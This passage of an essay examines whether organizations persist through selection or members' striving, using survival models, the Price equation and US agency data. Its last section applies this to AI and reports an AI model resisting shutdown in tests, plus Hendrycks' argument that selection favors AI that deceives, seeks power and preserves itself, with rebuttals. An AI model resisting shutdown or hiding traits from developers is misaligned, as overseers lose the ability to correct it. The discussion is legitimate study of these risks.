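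Under this policy, the firm is certain to fail eventually. Its capital never rises above the limit, so a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. If the chance of such a run is *p* each time the firm starts again from the limit, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

A firm that pays out a fixed amount smaller than its average earnings has no such limit. Its capital tends to grow, and a large enough reserve can absorb almost any run of losses. If the firm earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out *w* a year and starts with capital *y*, its chance of never failing is

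1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

when *m* is greater than *w*, and zero otherwise. Suppose that a firm starts with $8 million and earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, so that *s* = 4. If it pays out $0.5 million a year, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 × 8/4 = −2, and the chance of never failing is 86 percent. The table compares three payout rules at an interest rate of 5 percent.

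| Payout rule | Expected payouts, discounted | Alive after 50 years | Alive after 200 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million (maximizes profit) | $19.6 million | 67% | 19% | 0% |
| $0.8 million a year | $13.2 million | 65% | 56% | 55% |
| $0.5 million a year | $9.3 million | 87% | 86% | 86% |

The first rule is worth more than twice as much to the owners as the third, but no firm that follows it lasts forever.

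Dutta and Radner show that investors would often fund the other two rules, contrary to what Friedman's defenders might argue. The third rule offers $9.3 million in discounted payouts for $8 million, or about $1.16 per dollar, so it would still attract investors who could get $1.10 per dollar elsewhere. A firm with an unusually good business can therefore satisfy its investors without maximizing profit. Competition for funds would remove this freedom only if others could copy the best business instantly and without limit.

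The maximizers' share of all firms also falls toward zero when new firms keep entering. Suppose founders start ten firms with the first rule and ten with the third every year. The number of maximizers levels off at about 1,200, because each lasts 121 years on average, while the number of cautious firms keeps growing. The maximizers' share falls slowly, from 50 percent to 44 percent after a century and 12 percent after a thousand years, and few industries stay the same for that long. With these figures, the theorem undermines Friedman's argument in principle, but we can't infer much from it about firms in an ordinary market. The effect would appear sooner among firms with riskier earnings or smaller reserves.

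The result also depends on what we mean by profit. Nelson and Winter meant earnings, whether or not the owners ever receive them. A firm that maximized those earnings would pay out nothing and would survive better than any in the table. Dutta and Radner rejected this definition because investors would never get any return. They acknowledged that someone might take over a firm with a large pile of cash in order to pay the cash out, which would remove some of the most cautious firms from the market.

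### Which goal the survivors seem to have

Late in the history of such an industry, most firms would have large reserves and modest payouts. Selection would have filled the market with firms that act as if their goal were survival rather than profit. Some owners might actually have that goal, but others might simply dislike paying dividends, or have inherited a payout rule that nobody ever questioned.

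Competition can produce firms that seem to want to hurt their rivals. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms large enough to affect one another's profits. Suppose two breweries each earn $10 million, and one floods the market with cheap beer. Its profit falls to $8 million, but its rival's falls to $5 million. If the less profitable brewery is more likely to close, giving up profit has improved the aggressive brewery's chances of outlasting its rival.

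An "as if" description predicts what firms will do only under conditions like those that selected them. If a new tax made large reserves dangerous, an owner who wanted the firm to survive would spend them, while one who saved out of habit would keep saving. An observer could also mistake a profit-maximizing firm for one that seeks only to survive. In Dutta and Radner's model, a profit-maximizing firm that is almost out of capital chooses the same projects as one that sought only to survive, because a bankrupt firm pays its owners nothing. Once it has recovered, it switches to the projects with the highest average earnings, even if they are riskier.

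## Objections to population ecology as a theory of organizations

Alchian was explaining industries rather than individual firms, so he could ignore what owners intended. Organizational ecologists likewise set aside intentions to explain populations of organizations, and critics have attacked this approach since the 1970s. Some critics think it obscures the people and companies with the power to shape a market. Others object to basic terms such as "birth" and "death", or deny that organizations evolve in Darwin's sense.

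### Power and choice

The sociologist Charles Perrow complained in 1979 that population ecology removes much of the power, conflict and social class from the study of society. Van der Linden (1990) repeats the warning in *Labour History and Organizational Ecology*, but thinks ecologists could avoid the problem. For example, a country's largest brewer might persuade the government to require an expensive license, raising the yearly death rate of small breweries from 5 to 12 percent. An ecologist could measure the increase accurately and attribute it to regulation, but would not have explained who wanted the requirement or how they got it.

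Astley and Van de Ven argued that large organizations can often escape selection. They cited evidence that turnover among large corporations fell markedly during the twentieth century, and that consolidated companies with less than half of their market failed nearly three times as often as those with more. A large company can operate in several niches, move money out of a declining business and make it harder for rivals to enter. Even Howard Aldrich, who helped develop the selection approach, accepted that it works better for small, powerless organizations.

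Singh and Lumsden reply that many ecological studies include large organizations, and that well over 100 companies left the Fortune 500 in the five years before 1989. But most of them left because of acquisitions, mergers, buyouts or a decline in size, so the figure is weak evidence that large companies often fail. Singh and Lumsden also concede that selection probably matters less for large organizations.

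Astley and Van de Ven also thought that ecologists were wrong to infer the power of the environment from studies of whole populations. In a study of hundreds of firms, no single firm's decisions will make much difference to the total, however much they matter to that firm. If 10 of a city's 100 restaurants close every year, the closure rate is steady even if which ten close depends entirely on how well the owners manage them. Van der Linden compares this to life insurance, where insurers can predict how many policyholders will die in a year although each death has its own cause.

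This is a good objection to the inference, but it does not cast doubt on the death rates themselves. Singh and Lumsden also reject the broader charge that the theory is deterministic. The theory is probabilistic, so an organization poorly suited to its environment may still last a long time. And because the environment consists mainly of other organizations, its effects are partly the effects of other people's decisions. But this last point also supports Perrow, because it then matters whose decisions they are.

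Ecologists can take politics into account. William Barnett and Glenn Carroll studied American telephone companies between 1902 and 1942. They found that large and small companies had benefited from each other's presence at first, but became competitors because of the Kingsbury Commitment, which restricted the dominant company. Ecologists can show in this way how a political decision affected a population, but they need other methods to explain why it was made.

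### What counts as a death

In 1988, Ruth Young argued that ecologists had borrowed terms such as species, birth and death from biology without defining them well enough for organizations. Freeman and Hannan published a rebuttal the following year. Singh and Lumsden thought no definition of birth and death would work everywhere, and researchers only need one that is reasonable for the population they study. They suggested defining birth and death as the start and end of an organization's existence as a legal entity, since a legal entity can take on obligations and be held liable for them.

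Legal status can still be misleading. A shop owner may close an indebted company and reopen a week later under a new one, with the same staff and customers, so that the register shows a death and a birth. Conversely, a company may remain a legal entity after a buyer has taken over all its important decisions.

These choices can change a study's results considerably. Suppose that 5 percent of firms close each year and another 5 percent change their names. If a researcher working from old directories mistakes the new names for new firms, the measured death rate doubles, and the time it takes for half the firms to disappear appears to fall from 13.5 years to 6.6. Many of the apparently new firms also have decades of experience, which makes new firms look safer than they are.

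Acquisitions can hide the effect of age in another way. Suppose that the yearly failure rate falls from 20 percent among one-year-old firms to 5 percent among ten-year-old firms, while the acquisition rate rises from 1 to 8 percent. The failure rate falls by 75 percent, but the combined rate falls by only 38 percent, from 21 to 13 percent.

When two organizations merge into a third, the researcher also has to decide whether the third is new. Van der Linden reports that among the 479 American labor unions in Hannan and Freeman's records, those formed by merger were the least likely to disband, followed by those that had broken away from an existing organization, and then by those started from scratch. Counting merged unions as new therefore puts some of the safest unions in the youngest group and makes the liability of newness look smaller.

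The most serious problem arises when researchers count a radical change of form as a death, which would settle the dispute between selection and adaptation by definition. Suppose that 40 of 100 carriage makers close, 20 switch to making cars and newcomers start another 30 car companies. If researchers count each switch as a death in one population and a founding in the other, they will record 60 deaths, 50 foundings and no adaptation, even though 40 percent of the car makers are old firms that changed.

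Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by recording closures, acquisitions, mergers and changes of form separately, then choosing the events that suit their question. A study of whether reliability prevents failure should leave out sales of profitable firms, while a study of how many independent competitors remain should count them.

### Making the theory precise

Van der Linden found other terms vague, including "change of the environment", and thought that parts of Hannan and Freeman's argument did not follow logically. In 1994, Gábor Péli and colleagues published a translation of inertia theory into first-order logic, which was one way to find such problems.

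Two of Hannan and Freeman's theorems conflict if taken literally. According to Theorem 3, death rates fall with age, but according to Theorem 4, attempts to reorganize raise them. An organization that reorganizes at age ten will be older at eleven but may be more likely to die. A sympathetic reader assumes that Theorem 3 applies only if nothing else changes, but a translation into formal logic has to state that condition. Péli and colleagues therefore limited claims about aging to periods without reorganization.

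Other conflicts are harder to remove. The liability of newness implies that an organization's death rate falls from its founding, whereas the liability of adolescence implies that it rises first. A theory in first-order logic that contains both claims without restriction is useless, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

In their 2007 book *Logics of Organization Theory*, Hannan, László Pólos and Carroll handled such conflicts with the default logic of their 2002 paper, in which a more specific rule overrides a general one. For example, the general rule may be that organizations become less likely to fail as they age, and the specific rule that organizations living on their founders' savings become more likely to fail as the savings run out. Only the specific rule applies to a six-month-old firm living on savings. If two rules conflict and neither is more specific, no conclusion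 follows, and the theorist knows that the theory needs another assumption. Theorists can explain away any awkward result by adding an exception, so they need to state the exceptions before they see the data.

The book also offered a new definition of organizational form, which partly answers Young. An organization belongs to a form to the extent that an audience, such as customers or investors, regards it as a member. If most beer drinkers consider a brewery a craft brewery but some consider it a mass producer, it is a partial member of the craft brewery form. This definition is clearer than a list of shared features, but to apply it researchers need evidence of what audiences thought at the time, which old directories rarely contain.

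McCay (2025), in *The Evolution of Management Population Ecology Theory*, goes too far in concluding that the theory has expanded little since 2005. That conclusion leaves out the 2007 book and the later model by Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos that links death rates to capital. McCay's review is also unreliable because it presents the 1977 article as support for the adaptation view that Hannan and Freeman were attacking. But many of the best-known population studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and some of the theory's founders have since turned to related questions. In *Concepts and Categories* (2019), for example, Hannan and several colleagues studied how people sort organizations and other things into categories.

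### Whether organizations have descendants

One objection that better definitions do not answer is that organizational ecology is not a Darwinian theory. The philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz first argued this in 2009 and restated it in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2014). They object that organizational ecologists define a population as a set of organizations with the same form. An organization that changes its form leaves the set, so nothing fundamentally new can appear within a population.

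A biological population is a group of organisms connected by ancestry and mating. Its members can change without limit over the generations and still belong to it. Successful organisms leave offspring that resemble them. Reydon and Scholz argue that successful organizations do not "breed true" because they do not breed at all. Founders can take their routines from anywhere. If this is right, ecologists can describe how existing forms become more or less common, but they can't explain where new forms come from.

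The problem with sets is the easier one to fix. Haveman and David define populations by their members' shared dependence on an environment, so a newspaper can change a great deal and remain in the population as long as it depends on the same readers and advertisers. However, two newspapers can depend on the same readers without being related by descent.

Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, agrees that populations should not be treated as sets, but considers the theory compatible with Darwinism and incomplete only because it lacks a mechanism of inheritance. To supply one, Dollimore uses the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure largely intact when it is copied. An interactor, such as an organism, interacts as a whole with its environment, and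 its success affects which replicators get copied. In business, routines would be the replicators and firms the interactors.

Reydon and Scholz accept that routines may be replicators, but reply that evolution also requires successful firms to produce more firms like themselves. In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2013), Dollimore gives examples of firms doing this. Employees often leave a firm to start a similar one, and research on hard disk drive makers found that the know-how they took with them affected the new firm's survival. Franchise owners closely copy a proven formula. Dollimore also compares mergers to mating.

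Franchises and firms started by former employees are good examples of organizations with parents. Mergers are less convincing examples because they usually reduce the number of organizations. Even where new firms clearly descend from old ones, the routines that spread depend on which old firms have the most descendants. If people mostly leave to start their own businesses when their employer is in trouble, copying could spread the routines of failing firms.

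Much of the research would hold even if Reydon and Scholz were right. For example, small firms would still die more often than large ones, whether or not the process is Darwinian. But Hannan and Freeman set out to explain why there are so many kinds of organizations, which requires explaining how new kinds arise.

### Selection by persistence alone

Some philosophers and biologists deny that natural selection requires reproduction. Frédéric Bouchard argued in 2011 that a community of several species can evolve because some of its parts persist longer than others. Doolittle's *Darwinizing Gaia* considers the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life on Earth forms a self-regulating system. Biologists had objected that there is only one Gaia and it has no offspring. Doolittle proposes, among other things, extending Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to include differences in persistence.

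Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen developed a related idea called "It's the song, not the singer". *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) explains that it replaces the requirement of reproduction with the requirement that the same patterns persist over time. A hospital's procedure for handing over patients at night could be such a pattern, since it may last fifty years while the entire staff changes several times.

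*Populations without Reproduction* (Charbonneau, 2014) distinguishes two things that reproduction does for a population, which are generating new members and preserving traits. Other processes can do both. For example, new hospitals may resemble successful old ones because their founders read the same textbooks, even if no particular hospital is their parent. This weakens Reydon and Scholz's argument if the textbooks tend to record what successful hospitals do. Biologists continue to debate the issue, and *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that do not replicate, such as the networks of molecules that preceded life.

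If surviving firms keep changing, survival alone can do more than preserve some of the original kinds. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a death rate of 5 percent a year and no new ones enter. Each firm also has a 1 percent chance a year of finding a safeguard that halves its death rate, and it can find several. After a century, fewer than 40 firms remain, with an average of about two safeguards each. The average would be one if safeguards didn't affect survival, so selection has about doubled it without any copying. But the expected number of survivors with five or more safeguards is less than one.

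Now suppose that whenever a firm closes, someone opens a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. After a century, firms still have about two safeguards on average, but the population remains at 1,000, and more than 20 firms have at least five. Copying maintains enough successful firms for some to make further rare discoveries. Without copying, the original firms eventually all close and their safeguards are lost.

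In both cases, firms acquire the safeguards by changing themselves. If those changes affect the core, inertia theory implies that they should be rare and dangerous, so persistence alone would explain few of the elaborate arrangements in old organizations. Small changes to the periphery could accumulate more easily. Firms might make them by accident, as Alchian's imperfect imitators did, or deliberately, to keep themselves alive, and the numbers in the example would be the same either way.

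## Whether persistence comes from selection or from striving

Old organizations often seem determined to survive. They keep large reserves, cultivate allies in government and fight proposals to close them. One explanation is selection, which filtered organizations for traits that happen to make them last, whether or not anyone cared about survival. Another is striving, in which leaders or members act to keep the organization alive because they expect their actions to have that effect. The two can also work together, if some organizations have members who try harder to keep them open and selection removes the others. A century after a firm acquired a safeguard, nobody may be able to tell whether it did so by accident or because somebody wanted the firm to survive.

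Theorem 1 states that selection favors inert organizations, so it explains persistence by the removal of less inert ones. But Hannan and Freeman also remarked in their 1984 article that organizations become ends in themselves, and that members' stakes in an organization grow as it ages. A nurse with twenty years toward a pension, for example, loses more if her hospital closes than one who started last month. If so, members may fight closure harder as an organization ages, which selection alone would not explain.

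Selection could favor striving. Suppose half of 1,000 firms have owners who will put their own savings into the firm in a bad year, and this lowers those firms' yearly death rate from 6 to 4 percent. If no owner changes and no new firms enter, such owners will run about 65 percent of the surviving firms after thirty years. Many of their firms are still open because of the owners' efforts, but these owners make up a larger share than at the start because selection removed more of the other firms.

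However, selection favors striving only if it prevents more closures than it causes. A charity that spends a fifth of its budget lobbying against its own closure has less to spend on its work and may lose its donors.

### Resisting change, resisting closure and expanding

An organization said to "want to survive" may resist change, resist closure or try to expand. It can do any of these without the others, though people often treat them as one tendency.

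The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity now called the March of Dimes, raised money to fight polio. After a vaccine largely achieved that goal in the 1950s, the charity avoided closing by changing its stated goals and turning to birth defects. According to inertia theory, stated goals are the hardest core feature of an organization to change.

Other organizations close with little resistance. The US government set up the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to deal with failed savings and loan associations, and closed it in 1995. Lewis (2002) cites it in *The Politics of Agency Termination* as an example of an agency with a limited task. In his data, such temporary agencies had about 3.7 times the death rate of otherwise similar ones. Such an agency can have rigid procedures and still shut down when its work is done.

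Expansion can even lead to closure. The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology. According to *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Republicans eliminated the office in 1995, after winning control of Congress.

Selection for reliability directly predicts only resistance to change, because the routines that make an organization reliable also make it hard to change. The theory would predict resistance to closure only if organizations also had lasting differences in how they respond to the threat of closure, and if resisting prevented more closures than it caused.

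Large organizations die less often than small ones (the liability of smallness), which is part of the argument that selection favors expansion. But selection can favor a tendency to expand only if some organizations keep that tendency for a long time, and if expanding is not so dangerous that it cancels the advantage of being large. Evidence that old organizations are hard to change is therefore little help in predicting whether they will fight closure or try to grow.

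### The Price equation

George Price, an American who had taken up population genetics late in his career, published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One part comes from differences in survival, and the other from changes in the survivors themselves. For organizations, we can write it as

Δ*M* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is an organization's trait value, *w* is its chance of surviving, and *M* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* in the original population. Δ means "change in", and E means the average over the original organizations. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *wz* minus *WM*. It is positive if organizations with more of the trait survive more often. The second term is the average change among survivors.

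Suppose the trait is the share of orders that an organization delivers on time. Of 100 organizations, half deliver 80% of their orders on time and have a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years. The other half deliver 40% on time and have a 60% chance of surviving. The average on-time share is 60%, and the average chance of survival is 75%.

Multiplying trait by survival gives 0.72 for the first group and 0.24 for the second, or 0.48 on average. The product of the averages is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, so the covariance is 0.03. Dividing this by the average survival rate of 0.75 gives a 0.04 increase in the average trait. Counting the survivors gives the same result. On average, 45 organizations survive from the first group and 30 from the second, so selection alone raises the average trait from 0.60 to (45 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4)/75 = 0.64.

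If each survivor also improves by 0.05, the second term is 0.05 and the average rises to 0.69. The total increase is then 0.09, of which selection contributed 0.04.

New organizations add a third term:

*e* × (*N* − *S*)

where *e* is the entrants' share of the new population, *N* is their average trait value and *S* is the survivors' average. Suppose 25 new organizations with an average of 0.62 replace the 25 that died. The third term is 0.25 × (0.62 − 0.69) = −0.0175, so the total increase falls from 0.09 to 0.0725. The entrants are better than the original population but worse than the survivors, so they lower the average.

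The equation is true by definition, so it is useful for bookkeeping but limited as evidence about causes. Organizations that deliver on time may survive because they also have rich owners. The first term would be 0.04 whether they survived because of timely delivery or because of their owners' wealth.

The equation also does not separate selection from striving. Suppose the punctual organizations have a 0.9 chance of surviving only because their leaders beg donors for help in bad years, and would otherwise have a 0.6 chance like the rest. Without the begging, the covariance would be zero, so all of the 0.04 depends on striving, even though the equation correctly assigns it to selection. Striving can also contribute to the second term, if staff become more punctual because they fear closure.

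A researcher could learn more by using *z* to measure striving itself, for example by how much of its reserves an organization would spend to avoid closing. The first term would show whether selection favors striving, and the second whether organizations strive more as they age. Hannan and Freeman's remark about members' stakes suggests that they do. But this requires measuring striving in the same organizations more than once, starting before the weakest have died.

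### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists have made similar calculations for productivity, which is easier to measure. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census records of American manufacturing plants. They defined an industry's productivity as the average of its plants' productivity, weighted by each plant's share of the industry, and divided its growth into these parts:

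- **Within plants:** the change in each continuing plant's productivity, multiplied by its original share.
- **Between plants:** the change in each continuing plant's share, multiplied by how far its original productivity was above or below the industry average.
- **Cross term:** the change in a plant's share multiplied by the change in its productivity.
- **Net entry:** the contribution of new plants that were more productive than the original average, plus the gain from losing plants that were less productive.

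The table gives the results for 1977 to 1987 as shares of total growth. Productivity relative to all inputs (labor, capital and materials) grew by about 10 percent, and output per hour by about 21 percent.

| Measure | Within plants | Between plants | Cross term | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of all inputs | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| The same, using each plant's average share over the period | 65% | 10% | None | 25% |
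| Output per hour | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |

On each measure, net entry accounts for between a quarter and 30 percent of growth. How the rest is divided depends heavily on the method. In the first row, a third of growth comes from plants that became more productive and also gained market share. If a plant improves and then takes customers from its rivals, both adaptation and selection have contributed, and any formula for dividing the credit needs an arbitrary rule. The second row uses average shares, which splits this cross term between the other columns.

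The third row has a negative cross term because many plants became more productive while cutting their workforce. In the steel industry, some of the growth came from small new mills replacing large old ones, but many existing plants also adopted new equipment. Foster and colleagues found that changes within plants accounted for 93 percent of the industry's growth in output per hour. This is evidence that old plants can change their core technology and survive. It does not show how risky the attempt was, because plants that closed partway through count only as exits.

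The period of study also matters. Over one year, new plants accounted for about 1 percent of American manufacturing employment and closing plants for about 2 percent. Over ten years the figures were 26 and 28 percent. Studies of whole decades therefore tend to find a large effect from entry and exit, and studies of yearly changes find very little. The effect also varies by industry. The working-paper version of *Aggregate Productivity Growth* reports that net entry was dominant in the service industries it covered.

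*Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* argues that the usual methods mismeasure the effect of entry and exit. For Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, it estimates the error at up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth, and finds that shifts in market share among surviving firms mattered much more than other methods suggest.

The earlier example shows how such errors can arise. Foster and colleagues compare entrants with the original average. Under their method, the 25 new organizations contribute 0.25 × (0.62 − 0.60) = +0.005. If the new organizations are compared with the survivors instead, they contribute −0.0175. The total change is the same either way, but the sign of the entrants' contribution depends on the comparison.

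These studies are the best available measurements of selection and adaptation in an economy, but they bear only indirectly on organizational survival. The American data cover plants rather than firms, so a company that closes an old factory and opens a better one contributes to net entry, even though the company has adapted. And a manager who makes a plant more productive may want to keep it open or may just want a larger bonus.

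### How long government agencies last

Government agencies do not have to make a profit, so market selection cannot explain why they last. If they rarely die, striving is an obvious alternative explanation. Carpenter and Lewis quote a 1950 account by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, in which every agency looks to legislators, clients and other groups for the power it needs to continue its program and survive. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that agencies become safer with age, and Carpenter and Lewis trace this view to the idea that ties to clients strengthen over time.

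Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, seemed to support this view. Of 421 agencies in the executive departments of the US government, only 27 had died. But as Lewis points out, Kaufman included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 is missing from his data, while one founded in 1930 and still open in 1973 counts as a survivor.

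Lewis instead followed 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. He gives the share as 62 percent, but his counts imply 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8 percent of agencies closed each year. The agencies were far from immortal, but they closed at a lower rate than listed companies, for which Daepp and colleagues' half-life estimates imply roughly 6 percent a year.

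Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Another agency usually takes over the work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. Government activities therefore last longer than the agencies that perform them. The laws that require an activity may be enough to preserve it, even if nobody in the agency tries to save it.

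Agencies also face selection, though it is political. Lewis found that an agency's death rate was 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was founded. Agencies created by law died at about half the rate of those created by executive order, because closing them takes another law. Legislators sometimes choose an agency's structure to protect it from later opponents, so a trait that helps it survive may reflect its founders' intentions even if its own staff never strive to keep it alive.

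The effect of age is more complicated than Downs expected. Using Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis found that the death rate rises until about five years after an agency is founded, then falls. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing, and hesitate to close one because closure is expensive and hard to reverse. The later decline could mean that agencies build up support, but it would also occur if the weakest agencies closed first.

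Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, tested whether agencies survive by adapting. They followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 closed, and recorded every change in each agency's official statement of its mission. Forty-two agencies never changed their statement, while 13 changed theirs at least 20 times. Overall, whether an agency changed its mission had no clear effect on its survival.

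The timing of a change mattered more. Agencies that changed their mission one year before new legislation affecting them had 7.4 times the death rate of others, and those that changed it two years before had 4.1 times the rate. Agencies that changed their mission two years after new legislation had an 88 percent lower death rate. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency is safer waiting for instructions than changing on its own initiative. But each estimate depends on only about 50 or 60 of the 4,885 yearly observations. Leaders may also have changed the mission because they already saw hostile legislation coming.

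### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Striving, like reorganizing, can look harmful because organizations in trouble do most of it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agencies face a serious threat of closure, and 80 of them fight it. Fighting lowers a threatened agency's risk of closing from 40 to 25 percent. The other 900 agencies have a 2 percent risk and no reason to fight. Of the agencies that fight, 25 percent close, compared with about 3 percent of those that do not, even though fighting saves about twelve agencies.

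The table lists some observations that would favor one explanation over the others.

| Observation | Explanation it favors | Evidence from US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Traits present at founding predict survival even when nobody acts to save the organization | Filtering | Partial: agencies created by law last longer, but Lewis did not measure later efforts to save them |
| Among equally threatened organizations, those that fight closure survive more often | Striving | A few cases |
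| The same organizations fight harder as their members' stakes grow | Striving | Missing |
| Organizations that fought hard from the start become a larger share of their cohort | Selection for striving | Missing |
| Old organizations fight harder in populations where more organizations die | Selection for striving | Missing |

The few cases include four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) examines why the National Endowment for the Arts survived when the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment did not. It attributes the endowment's survival to a strong network of groups with an interest in its work. With only four agencies, many other differences between them could explain the result. The explanation also depends partly on outsiders,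 who may have defended the endowment because they wanted grants for the arts, regardless of what its staff did.

Evidence from Britain points the same way. Boin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Dommett and Skelcher, which found that when agencies were threatened with closure, their defense strategies mattered.

Even when leaders openly defend their organization, their motives may be unclear. Carpenter and Lewis quote Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, who told Congress in 1996 that abolishing her department would save little money because most of its programs would have to continue. She had an interest in saying so, but she may also have been right. To show that she was striving, we would need to know whether she would have made the same argument about another department.

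Comparing closures in which staff lost their jobs with closures in which they were transferred may be a better test of motives. In the mid-1990s, Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its jobs and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of the staff moved to the US Geological Survey. If members fight closure mainly to keep their jobs, the Bureau of Mines staff should have resisted harder. If they value the organization as an end in itself, the promise of a transfer should have made little difference. Two agencies are too few to show much, but Lewis's 251 closures may include enough of both kinds for a comparison, if records survive of which staff kept their jobs and how staff responded to the threat of closure.

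## Whether selection acts on deployed AI systems

Firms and agencies contain people who may want them to survive, which makes it hard to tell whether they persist through those people's efforts or through selection. AI systems raise a similar problem, because an AI agent, a program that uses a trained model to carry out a task in several steps, may resist shutdown when it cannot otherwise finish the task. According to Chin (2026) in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Palisade Research found in October 2025 that the model Grok 4 interfered with its own shutdown in about 90 percent of tests, even when instructed to prioritize allowing shutdown above everything else.

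Selection could make AI systems persist even if no system acts to prevent its replacement. For example, if users dislike replacing an assistant that has learned their preferences, assistants that remember preferences would stay in use longer, and developers would copy the feature.

The unit of selection can also vary. A company may retire a model but train the next one with the same data and methods. Or it may keep the model and change only the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. Anyone who claims selection acts on AI systems therefore has to specify whether it acts on models, methods or prompts.

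### The argument that selection will favor selfish AI

The best-known argument that selection will give AI systems harmful traits comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents differ from one another, because companies, armies and private users want them for different purposes.
2. New agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what already exists. Even a model trained from scratch usually owes its data and methods to its predecessors.
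3. Some agents spread more than others. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely appearing useful.
4. Competition between companies and between countries leads people to give agents more autonomy and relax safety measures, so human intentions have less influence on which agents spread.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.

**Conclusion:** The most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish. Hendrycks expects many of them to deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves.

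Premises 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They are easy to accept, but they are also true of kitchen knives, which differ, resemble earlier knives and sell at different rates. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on premises 4 and 5. Hendrycks supports these by comparing two instructions, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent given the second instruction has more options, so a company that uses that agent may outperform its rivals.

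Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. A popular payroll program that replaces clerks could also be selfish by this definition, but we can't infer from this whether it would resist being switched off.

Hendrycks attributes self-preservation in AI agents to both goal pursuit and selection. In his account, agents come to preserve themselves because they must keep running to achieve their goals, and those that persuade their overseers never to switch them off last longer. Selection would then make self-preservation common, much as it could favor firms whose owners strive to keep them open.

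### Why breeding need not produce selfishness

In 2025 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks had shifted between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's broad sense includes dog breeding, but the expectation of selfishness is based on wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. People have bred many dogs for obedience and killed those that attacked humans. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it made dogs less aggressive.

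Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI models met this test, since developers decided which ones to release, modify or abandon. But a domesticated population can still be dangerous, because the traits that spread depend on what the people choosing want. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might select AI weapons for how well they kill.

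Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves companies little choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers, regulators and courts made accidents expensive. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed security failures that contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline Pan Am.

They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. But they note that breeders controlled which animals and plants reproduced without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance. This comparison is only partly reassuring. Their own example of what can go wrong is a potato variety that turns poisonous, which people discover soon after eating it, whereas an AI system might fail only in rare circumstances that nobody has tested.

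A model that understood its developers' criteria could also hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a model would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what selection is supposed to explain. Selection would indeed not explain where the selfishness came from, but training a model to pursue goals might produce it, and selection could not remove it if developers could not detect it.

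AI systems may eventually design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case by replacing random mutation with directed design. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would not be blind here, because the AI would plan its successors. They may be right, but such planning would not protect people whose interests the AI ignored.

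Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous in one case, if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for many generations. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that return to breeding on their own.

### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They describe "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Simulations of this kind have produced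 parasites and deception.

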